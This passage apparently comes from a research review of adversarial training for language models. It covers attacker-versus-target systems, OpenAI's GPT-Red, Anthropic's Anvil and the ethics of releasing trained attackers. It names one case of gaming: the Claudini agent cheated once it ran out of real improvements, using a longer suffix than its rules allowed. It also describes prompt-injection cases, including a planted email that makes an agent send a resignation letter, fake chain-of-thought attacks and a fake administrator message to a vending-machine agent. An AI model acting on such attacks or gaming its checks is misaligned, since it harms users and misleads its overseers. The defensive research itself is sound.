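The left side is the result of training a target perfectly against a frozen attacker, and the right side is the result of retraining the attacker perfectly against a finished target. The middle is the best guarantee possible for any target. Real training is imperfect, but testing with a frozen attacker still tends to make a target look safer than it is.

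### One round of training

Paulus and colleagues tried a single round of this training on two models. For each one, AdvPrompter wrote 2,000 adversarial prompts, and they fine-tuned the model to refuse them. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning, as scored by a keyword judge.

| Target | Training requests, ASR@6 | New requests, ASR@6 | New requests, ASR@1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
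| Vicuna-7B | 90.7% → 3.9% | 81.8% → 3.8% | 43.3% → 0.9% | 47.1% → 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.2% → 2.1% | 93.3% → 1.9% | 58.7% → 0.0% | 59.4% → 59.1% |

These results are for a frozen attacker. After further training against the fine-tuned targets, AdvPrompter succeeded about a third as often as it had on the originals. For Mistral-7B, a third of the original ASR@1 would be about 20%, compared with 0% for the frozen attacker. So the training made the targets more robust, but by much less than you would conclude from the table.

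The MMLU scores show that the targets kept their general knowledge, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether they became too cautious. Every fine-tuning example ended in a refusal, and Paulus and colleagues did not test the targets on harmless requests that look harmful.

### Three rounds with two learners

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the process for three rounds, starting with two copies of Llama 3 8B. One copy was fine-tuned to write attacks and the other to follow instructions, without safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts, the target answered each one five times, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. Preference training then taught the attacker to favor prompts that had worked and the target to favor its safe answers. The target's training also included ordinary instruction data to keep the model useful.

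They then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| After round 1 | 88% | 59% | 15% | 7% |
| After round 2 | 91% | 91% | 51% | 25% |
| After round 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 74% |

The final target gave harmful answers to 3% of the original attacker's attempts and 74% of the latest attacker's. Even the latest attacker had not trained against the final target, because each round trains both models on the previous attacker's attempts against the previous target.

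Most of the results in the table depend on which model was trained last. New attackers succeeded 88% to 93% of the time against the target they had just trained on, while new targets limited the attacker they had just trained on to between 15% and 25%. The advantage of training last did not shrink over three rounds. The targets also showed almost no forgetting, since later targets resisted the older attackers better.

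The target looked much safer on fixed tests. Its failure rate fell from 62% to 7% on the SEAS test set, and from 20% to 2.5% on a set of human-written attacks. Wrongful refusals on XSTest stayed about the same. *SEAS* describes the result as comparable to GPT-4, which failed 15.5% of the time on the SEAS test set. But GPT-4 failed only 0.45% of the time on the human-written attacks.

When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, the attacker fell far behind the target. The final attacker succeeded only 1% of the time against the final target, and 7% of the time against the version it had just trained on. The target improved in both experiments, but the attacker kept up only in the first. Diao and colleagues present the two experiments as consistent and don't explain this difference. The Qwen attacker may have had too few successes to learn from.

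The attacker also became more effective against other models. The original Llama attacker succeeded on GPT-4 with 16% of its prompts, and the final version succeeded with 66%. A developer who trains a target this way therefore also produces an attacker that needs to be kept secure.

### One model playing both sides

In Self-RedTeam, the self-play system from *Chasing Moving Targets*, a single model writes attacks, answers them, and learns from both roles throughout training, so neither role trains against an old version of the other. The paper also gives a theoretical reason to train both sides. Let r be a reward that the target maximizes and the attacker minimizes, with r = 0 for a plain refusal and r below 0 for a harmful answer. If the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, then r is at least 0 for every prompt, which means the target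 gives no harmful answers.

The target could refuse everything and get a reward of 0, so its reward at the equilibrium can't be lower than that. If any prompt led to a reward below 0, the attacker would do better by sending that prompt every time, and the two would not be at an equilibrium.

This guarantee holds only if the attacker can find every prompt that works, which is the hard part. The reward model's mistakes also carry over into the guarantee, and if the target's answers are random, the guarantee covers only their average reward. The paper acknowledges that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

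The attacker rewrites 26,000 requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. It disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. The WildGuard classifier labels the results, and the target loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request, so a target that refused everything would lose half of its contests. The attacker gains the points that the target loses. The model also trains on ordinary conversations so that its answers stay useful.

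The table compares self-play with training the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, on a fixed set of attacks. DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and WildJailbreak is the dataset that supplied the training requests.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers, HarmBench with disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
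| Harmful answers, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play helped most on the test closest to its training data and gave no advantage on DAN. When the ordinary conversations were left out of training, it did better on DAN, at 4.0% compared with 12.2% for fixed attacks. But leaving them out also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well it follows instructions, from 37 to 21.

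The paper also tested attacks that adjust to the target's answers. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut PAIR's success rate from 22% to 11% and AutoDAN's from 17% to 10.5%. X-Teaming uses a team of models to plan an attack over several messages, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time after self-play. Self-play had trained the target on single messages, which may explain why it helped less against longer conversations.

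### Keeping joint training stable

Paulus later worked on AdvGame, a system in which the attacker and target are separate models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the contest should not be zero-sum, because the two sides' aims are not exact opposites. For example, a developer also wants good answers to harmless requests, which an attacker has no reason to care about. AdvGame updates both models at the same time because taking turns can be unstable. It trains them on comparisons between outputs instead of absolute scores.

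Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft made the opposite choice in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their system, AdvGRPO, freezes either the attacker or the target while it updates the other, and switches every ten steps. The target is rewarded for being safe on harmful requests and helpful on harmless ones, both scored by GPT-4.1.

AdvGRPO also changes how GRPO combines several rewards. Adding them up first would let the one that varies most drown out the others. AdvGRPO instead calculates an advantage for each reward c separately and then adds them with weights:

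A_i = Σ w_c (r_c,i − mean(r_c)) / std(r_c)

It then rescales the results across the whole batch. Because the weights apply after the division, a reward with a small weight has a small effect as long as other rewards vary elsewhere in the batch. This avoids the problem Wen and colleagues had with RL-Hammer, where a tiny formatting reward dominated whenever every attack in a group failed.

The attacker trains alone before the two models train against each other. When both started untrained, the target soon blocked nearly every attack, because blocking weak attacks is easier than writing strong ones. This left both models with little to learn from.

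All the targets in the next table started as Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns of figures give the share of harmful prompts that worked, and the last two give the share of harmless requests that the target answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
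| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

AdvGame's target was the safest but refused almost a fifth of XSTest's harmless questions. AdvGRPO's targets answered more of these questions but were more vulnerable to WildJailbreak and DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target was unprepared for unfamiliar jailbreaks because their attacker relied on a few framings.

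They also conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust target. That may be right, but the target trained against the larger attacker also refused harmless requests more often (11.2% of those in WildJailbreak, compared with 4.4%), so some of its extra safety could come from being more cautious in general.

The figures in the Self-RedTeam row come from AdvGame's tests. Self-RedTeam's own paper reports 22.2% on DAN and 96.0% on XSTest for a target based on the same model, so the two groups may have tested different versions.

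AdvGRPO's results do not settle whether the two sides should take turns. Switching after every step instead of every ten raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak only from 21.8% to 22.9%, and no run became unstable. Starting with an untrained attacker raised it to 32.1%, and combining the rewards first raised it to 30.4%. But those two averages had standard deviations of 15 to 17 points over three runs, so even these larger differences are uncertain.

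### Repairing the reward model too

In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's preferences and then scores the target's answers during training. If it gives a high score to a harmful answer, further training will make that answer more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) therefore looks for faults in both the target and the reward model.

In Liang and colleagues' method, an uncensored language model writes each attack from a set of ready-made components, along with a harmful answer and a safe one. The attack then goes to the target, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. Some attacks fool only the target, some only the reward model, and some both. Liang and colleagues first retrain the reward model on the cases it got wrong, then use it to train the target on the attacks that worked.

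The attacker is never trained. Instead, after a success, the program raises the chance of choosing the same components again by at most 40% before rescaling. With this adjustment, the final target gave unsafe answers to 5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 12% when the program chose components uniformly.

The target, Qwen3-1.7B, gave unsafe answers to 25% of HarmBench requests after ordinary RLHF. Training only the target on 3,000 successful attacks reduced this to 14%. Repairing both the target and the reward model reduced it to 9% with 2,000 examples and 5% with 4,000. Repairing the reward model seems to have helped, since repairing both models with 2,000 examples worked better than training only the target with 3,000.

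Wrongful refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%. Without the training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, wrongful refusals rose to 19%, while unsafe answers to StrongREJECT's requests fell from 3% to 1%.

In a second round of attacks, the share of attempts that exposed a fault fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues say that most of the remaining cases were ambiguous and that removing them would make the model refuse too much. But the attacker was still limited to the same kinds of components, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would do against an attacker that can learn something new. Liang and colleagues also say that ARES is not designed to stop adversarial suffixes such as GCG's.

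### Training on a wider range of prompts

All of these targets can learn only from the attacks that their attackers find. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this leaves a gap, because natural prompts such as a request in the past tense can still get through. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), takes its prompts from a diffusion model. It aims to minimize

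E over (x, y) of max over δ of [log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(refusal | x + δ)]

where x is a prompt, y is a harmful answer, and δ is a disturbance to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the target. The average should cover the prompts that lead to harmful answers in ordinary language, and the maximum covers the worst disturbance to each one. Earlier methods worked mainly on the maximum and used a small fixed set of prompts for the average.

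DAT uses Inpainting, the diffusion attack described earlier, to sample 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer, and keeps the 16 that work best on the target. Another term in the loss keeps the target's answers to harmless requests close to its original ones. Hu and colleagues prove that using the diffusion model changes the average inner loss by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of that loss and ε is the average total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and the true ones. Nobody can measure ε, and if it is close to 1, the bound allows almost any result.

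The table gives ASRs on Llama 3 8B for 100 requests. The Best-of-N attack makes random changes to a request. The "Any" column counts a request as broken if any attack in the study succeeded, and the last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
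| Disturbances only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Only DAT did fairly well in every column. On Qwen2.5-14B, the "Any" figure was 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT. But DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from its results against Inpainting, the method that generated its training prompts. Against GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which it had not trained on, DAT did about as well as models trained on disturbances alone. The results show that a target can learn to resist a broad family of natural prompts, but they don't show that DAT resists unfamiliar attacks better than earlier methods do.

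After training with DAT, the Llama and Qwen models each refused more than half of the harmless questions. The Qwen model had answered 75% of them before training. When Hu and colleagues used gentler settings that kept compliance with harmless questions close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust to Inpainting as earlier methods were at their usual, stricter settings.

### When the attacker moves last

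*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on results like these. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers that adapted to each one. The defences included protective instructions, models trained on known attacks, filters outside the model, and checks that depend on a secret. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

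The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, evolutionary search, a language model trained with GRPO, and human attacks from a competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the automated attack that seemed most likely to work and ran it with plenty of compute. They also checked the successes by hand to exclude attacks that had only exploited the judge's errors.

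Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. So even a defence that withstands an automated attacker may fail against people.

Attacks on circuit breakers show how much the attacker's training matters. AmpleGCG-Plus, which had trained on the undefended model, almost always failed against them. The reinforcement-learning attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained against the defence succeeded on every HarmBench request. The two attackers also differed in method and requests, but such a large gap is hard to explain without adaptation.

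Drawing on research into image classifiers, Nasr and colleagues say that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness, but only when the program optimizes new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack it optimizes. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO all optimize new attacks during training. However, one of the 12 defences was a detector trained with a minimax objective, and it failed too.

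The 12 defences did not include any of the joint-training systems described above, so the study does not show that those systems would fail. But the main tests of Self-RedTeam, AdvGRPO and DAT use benchmark prompts and existing attack methods. They do not train a new attacker against the finished target, which is the test the 12 defences failed.

### Raising the attacker's cost

One reply is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker eventually beats it. Nasr and colleagues chose not to measure how much effort each defence took to break. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day should not count as secure in the way encryption does. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A provider that limits queries and suspends accounts may also stop someone long before they finish training an attack model.

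AdvPrompter gives a rough idea of the extra work for an attacker. If every request to Mistral-7B had the average chance of success, an attacker would have needed four attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding before the model was fine-tuned. A retrained attacker with a third of that average chance would need 14. Writing the extra attempts would take less than a minute, so most of the added time would be spent on retraining. Paulus and colleagues took about 16 hours to train AdvPrompter from scratch. That might deter someone with one question, but probably not someone who plans to sell thousands of attacks.

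Later work partly supports each side. Latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of Limbach and colleagues' trained diffusion attacker to a little more than half its rate against ordinary Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers gave little protection against the same attacker.

The DAT experiments also support both sides. Earlier forms of adversarial training kept GCG's success rate below 10% but mostly failed against Inpainting, so an attacker who switches methods may avoid most of the extra effort the defence was meant to impose. DAT removed much of that weakness, but nobody has published a test of how many queries a diffusion model trained against DAT would need to bring it back.

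## Trained attackers at AI companies, and who may have them

Retraining an attacker against a finished target takes a lot of compute and many queries, and a provider may suspend an outsider who tries it. AI companies don't risk suspension when they attack their own models, and they have far more compute than outsiders. OpenAI has published work on trained attackers since at least 2024, when Beutel and colleagues trained one to vary its goals and tactics. In July 2026 the company described a much larger attacker, GPT-Red.

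In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, with about as much compute as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run. The team included Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, who had worked on RL-Hammer, and Milad Nasr, who had led the study in which adaptive attackers broke 12 published defences.

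GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. These include indirect injections, which are hidden in material that an agent reads, and direct injections, in which the user tries to override instructions from a higher authority, such as a company's order never to reveal a password. GPT-Red had less training on ordinary jailbreaks, so its results are weaker evidence about how models respond to requests for dangerous information.

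### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues made most of the training exercises by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its agents, such as web research, coding and handling email. Each exercise goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a target model, a place where the attack can go, and a malicious goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, and revises it.
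3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. If the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach, the reward is 0.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the target carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target carries out the malicious goal. The target earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

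The target must finish its task, so it can't win by refusing everything. For direct injections, a program can often check whether the target broke its instructions. For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Wallace and colleagues also reject jailbreaks in which the attacker supplies the harmful material and only asks for a translation, because the answer would give the attacker no new information.

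The practice attempts in step 2 do not count toward the reward, so GPT-Red can use them to learn about the target. GPT-Red often receives the target's output probabilities and sometimes a full record of what the target did, which is more than black-box access. In a separate test, an attacker without this training succeeded more often when it revised one attack over a series of queries than when it used the same number of queries for independent attempts.

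Early attackers trained against a single target often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues reduced this by training against many targets that resist different attacks, so that no single attack works on all of them. In one early run with nine frozen targets, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. Attackers trained against a target that stayed fixed did worse on other models and were more likely to collapse.

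In smaller experiments, targets that trained alongside a learning attacker also became more robust than targets that trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could query the target and revise its attacks.

### GPT-Red against people and live systems

The best-known result comes from a private copy of a 2025 public contest in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human contestants in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

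Attack training explains only part of this gap. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 without attack training. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target. With access to the target, it did much better, though still worse than GPT-Red. They caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it has missed.

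A second comparison shows the effect of training more clearly, because GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to attack a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each model had three runs, so one lucky start is unlikely to explain the difference, but ten scenarios is a small test.

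GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then sent its attack to the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack posed as a message from a trusted administrator. An ordinary program that checked the sender's identity before changing a price might have stopped it, even if the model had accepted the message as genuine.

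An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". The attacker writes text that resembles the target's own reasoning, and the target treats that text as a conclusion it has already reached. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another group discovered the same kind of attack at about the same time.

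### What a success rate of 0.05% means

OpenAI also reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an average over all attempts, so it is an estimate of α rather than of the share of scenarios that GPT-Red can eventually break. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance, the chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^2000 ≈ 63%

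and about 6,000 attempts would raise it to 95%.

The same average could also come from a single weak scenario. If GPT-Red had a 5% chance of success per attempt in one scenario out of 100 and no chance in the others, an attacker who chose that scenario would have a 95% chance of succeeding within about 60 attempts.

Other tests of GPT-5.6 gave very different figures.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
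|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the copy of that contest | Under 4% |
| A collection of fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Hard attacks and settings held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row includes attacks chosen because they had often worked before, and whole areas, such as coding, that the injection training had left out. Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous cases make a perfect score impossible on some tests, so the real rates may be lower. Even so, the model was clearly much less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of attack than the 0.05% rate suggests.

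The second and third rows show why old attacks make a poor test. Every human attack from the contest failed, but up to 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in the same scenarios. At 4%, an attacker would need 74 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success. Wallace and colleagues point out that this test left out the safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker should do worse.

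A company's test with its own attacker can show that a new model resists that attacker better than the previous model did, and each successful attack reveals a flaw the company can fix. The test can't show how much more another attacker could achieve. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which made the test harder than replaying a fixed list, but its weights were frozen. Wallace and colleagues do not report results for a GPT-Red retrained on the finished GPT-5.6. In the *SEAS* experiments with Llama, new attackers succeeded about 90% of the time against targets that had just learned to resist their predecessors.

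OpenAI also says the extra robustness left GPT-5.6's normal abilities unaffected and did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim.

No outside group seems to have published a comparable test of GPT-5.6. The closest equivalents are contests run by Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an indirect-injection contest that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacks on agents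 take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. If that continues, outside testing will depend more on automated attackers.

### Earlier attackers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had already used a similar method on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning that could test each injection in a simulator before submitting it. The simulator returned the browser agent's full reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI hides that reasoning from users, so an outsider could not have trained an attacker in exactly this way.

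In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that neither OpenAI's human red-teamers nor outside reports had described. The company then trained the agent against these attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It published no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

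Google also ran automated injection attacks on its Gemini models and described them in 2025. Wallace and colleagues group that work with earlier systems, including Beutel and colleagues', that either prompted a model to attack or trained one on narrow goals in a few settings. They say GPT-Red's main advance is its scale and the range of its exercises, since other groups had already trained attackers and targets together.

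### General agents that look for attacks

A company may not need to train an attacker if its general models are good enough at research. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system that uses the company's model Claude to search for jailbreaks and design better safeguards. Claude appears to do this work as a general model, although it may also have had some training as an attacker.

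In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined, which pay outsiders who find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system needed no more than 48 hours.

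The system appears to be Anvil, because the same score recurs in 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anvil's release. It gives results in three areas:

- **Biology:** Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than people had in 23 of 24 tests, and tied in the other. In one of the bounties, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions.
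- **Cybersecurity:** Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours.
- **Information security:** Anvil found its first substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

The last comparison rests on one discovery by each side, so luck may have affected it greatly. If each side had a constant chance of success per request, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those chances would run from about 6 to 9,000. Anvil was therefore probably much more efficient, but the ratio of 235 is very imprecise. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, and the biology result depends on how it graded the severity of each jailbreak.

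*Claudini* (2026) has a general agent write the search program that finds attacks. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, starts with the code and results of more than 30 published methods, most of them derived from GCG. It proposes a new method, runs it on a fixed compute budget, studies the result and tries again, about 100 times.

The researchers first had the agent develop attacks on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for other models. The best new method got 80% of 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it, compared with 48% for the best published method. In a second experiment, the agent developed methods for forcing three older models to output random tokens. The best of these succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best tuned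 version of an older method. In those tests the attacker only had to make the model write one fixed word, which is much easier than making an agent steal data.

The agent does the research once, and the resulting method works on models it was not developed on. Each attack still needs its own search, whereas a trained attacker spreads that work across many attacks. The budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack on the safeguard model takes about 40 minutes on one A100 running at 40% of peak speed. The search also needs the target's weights, so it cannot attack GPT-5.6 or Claude directly.

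Most of the agent's progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. When the researchers gave it only GCG and internet access, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12. It also cheated after it ran out of real improvements, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed. The cheating lowered its loss in training but did not help on unseen targets.

### What each side has

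| | Developer | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | Weights, hidden reasoning and knowledge of the filters | Usually text answers, until the provider suspends the account |
| Access to an open model | Weights | Weights |
| Compute | As much as a large training run | Usually far less, unless a government pays |
| Timing | Must finish the model before seeing the attacks | Can train against the finished model |
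| After a fix | Can update a hosted model for everyone, but not downloaded copies | Needs a new attack on the hosted model, but can reuse old ones on old copies |

OpenAI argues that its access, compute and knowledge of its own defences can keep it ahead of outside attackers. This is plausible for a closed model, because the developer can run millions of attempts while an outsider may lose an account after a few. But outsiders still have an advantage in timing. They can study each new model until the next update, and the developer's own attacker has to anticipate what they will find.

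An attacker may also need only one success among many possible victims. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). This happened only in simulation. If each affected agent exposes m others and each copy has a chance p of working, the injection keeps spreading only if mp is greater than 1. If p is 4%, each agent must expose more than 25 others, and if p is 0.05%, more than 2,000. A developer can therefore slow the spread by making the model more robust or by limiting which agents can send messages, which outside commentators recommended to Cross's readers.

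A developer loses most of its advantages when it releases a model openly. Anyone can get the weights, nobody can suspend an account, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users can also remove the safety training. Skye and Eam tested a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered this way. It gave harmful help in 470 of 663 judgments, compared with 26 for Google's release.

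In their experiment, an agent, OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol, also spent 12 hours repairing the altered model by writing training examples and testing the results. This reduced harmful answers to 1 in 663, but wrongful refusals rose to 25 in 348, which exceeded the limit Skye and Eam had set. The altered model had made no wrongful refusals, and Google's release had made 8. The test used fixed questions, so it does not measure resistance to a trained attacker. Whoever removed the safety training also has no reason to install the repaired version.

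### Whether to release a trained attacker

Developers have made different choices about whether to release trained attackers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that hostile users can't get the abilities it trained into the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the company refuses to release it. Liao and Sun restricted access to AmpleGCG at first, while Guo and colleagues released Jailbreak-R1's trained attacker. *Claudini* published all its attack methods, arguing that they need white-box access and are not much stronger than earlier ones. It also argues that the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, so secrecy would mainly help attackers who find them anyway.

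The strongest reason to withhold an attacker is that anyone who downloads it avoids the cost of training one. In GPT-Red's case, few organizations could afford that training run. No one can recall weights that others have downloaded. The recipient could also keep training the attacker on a new target, as Red-TTT did with Jailbreak-R1's attacker, so a fix made in response to the released version might not last.

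Released attackers also become less effective as models improve, some faster than others. In Limbach and colleagues' tests, AmpleGCG, which generates gibberish, failed completely against most of the open targets, while Jailbreak-R1, which writes readable attacks, still had some success even against a commercial model. Delaying release may therefore remove most of the danger from a gibberish generator, but much less from one that writes readable attacks.

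However, outside researchers can't check a company's claims without a comparable attacker. Nobody outside OpenAI can run GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 to confirm the 0.05% figure, or on another company's model to see whether OpenAI's is more robust. Smaller developers may need such an attacker most, but they can't afford to train one. Jailbreak-R1's release has already helped researchers measure newer attacks, since Limbach and colleagues' study and Red-TTT both used it in their comparisons.

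Secrecy also protects less than it might seem to. Another group found the fake chain-of-thought attack independently, and GPT-5.5 beat the human contestants with only a prompt and access to the target. Withholding GPT-Red still denies attackers the extra skill it gained from training, which mattered most on the hard tasks. *Claudini* offers a reason for secrecy about methods, because its agent did far better with a library of published attacks than without one. Publishing methods now helps automated attackers as well as people.

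The case for release seems good for small attackers trained on old open models, and weak for one like GPT-Red. Companies can get some of the benefits of release without publishing weights. OpenAI told the vending machine's operators about the flaws GPT-Red had found, and Gray Swan runs private tests for AI companies using vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements. A similar arrangement could let an independent group run GPT-Red against several companies' models and publish the success rates without receiving the attacker.
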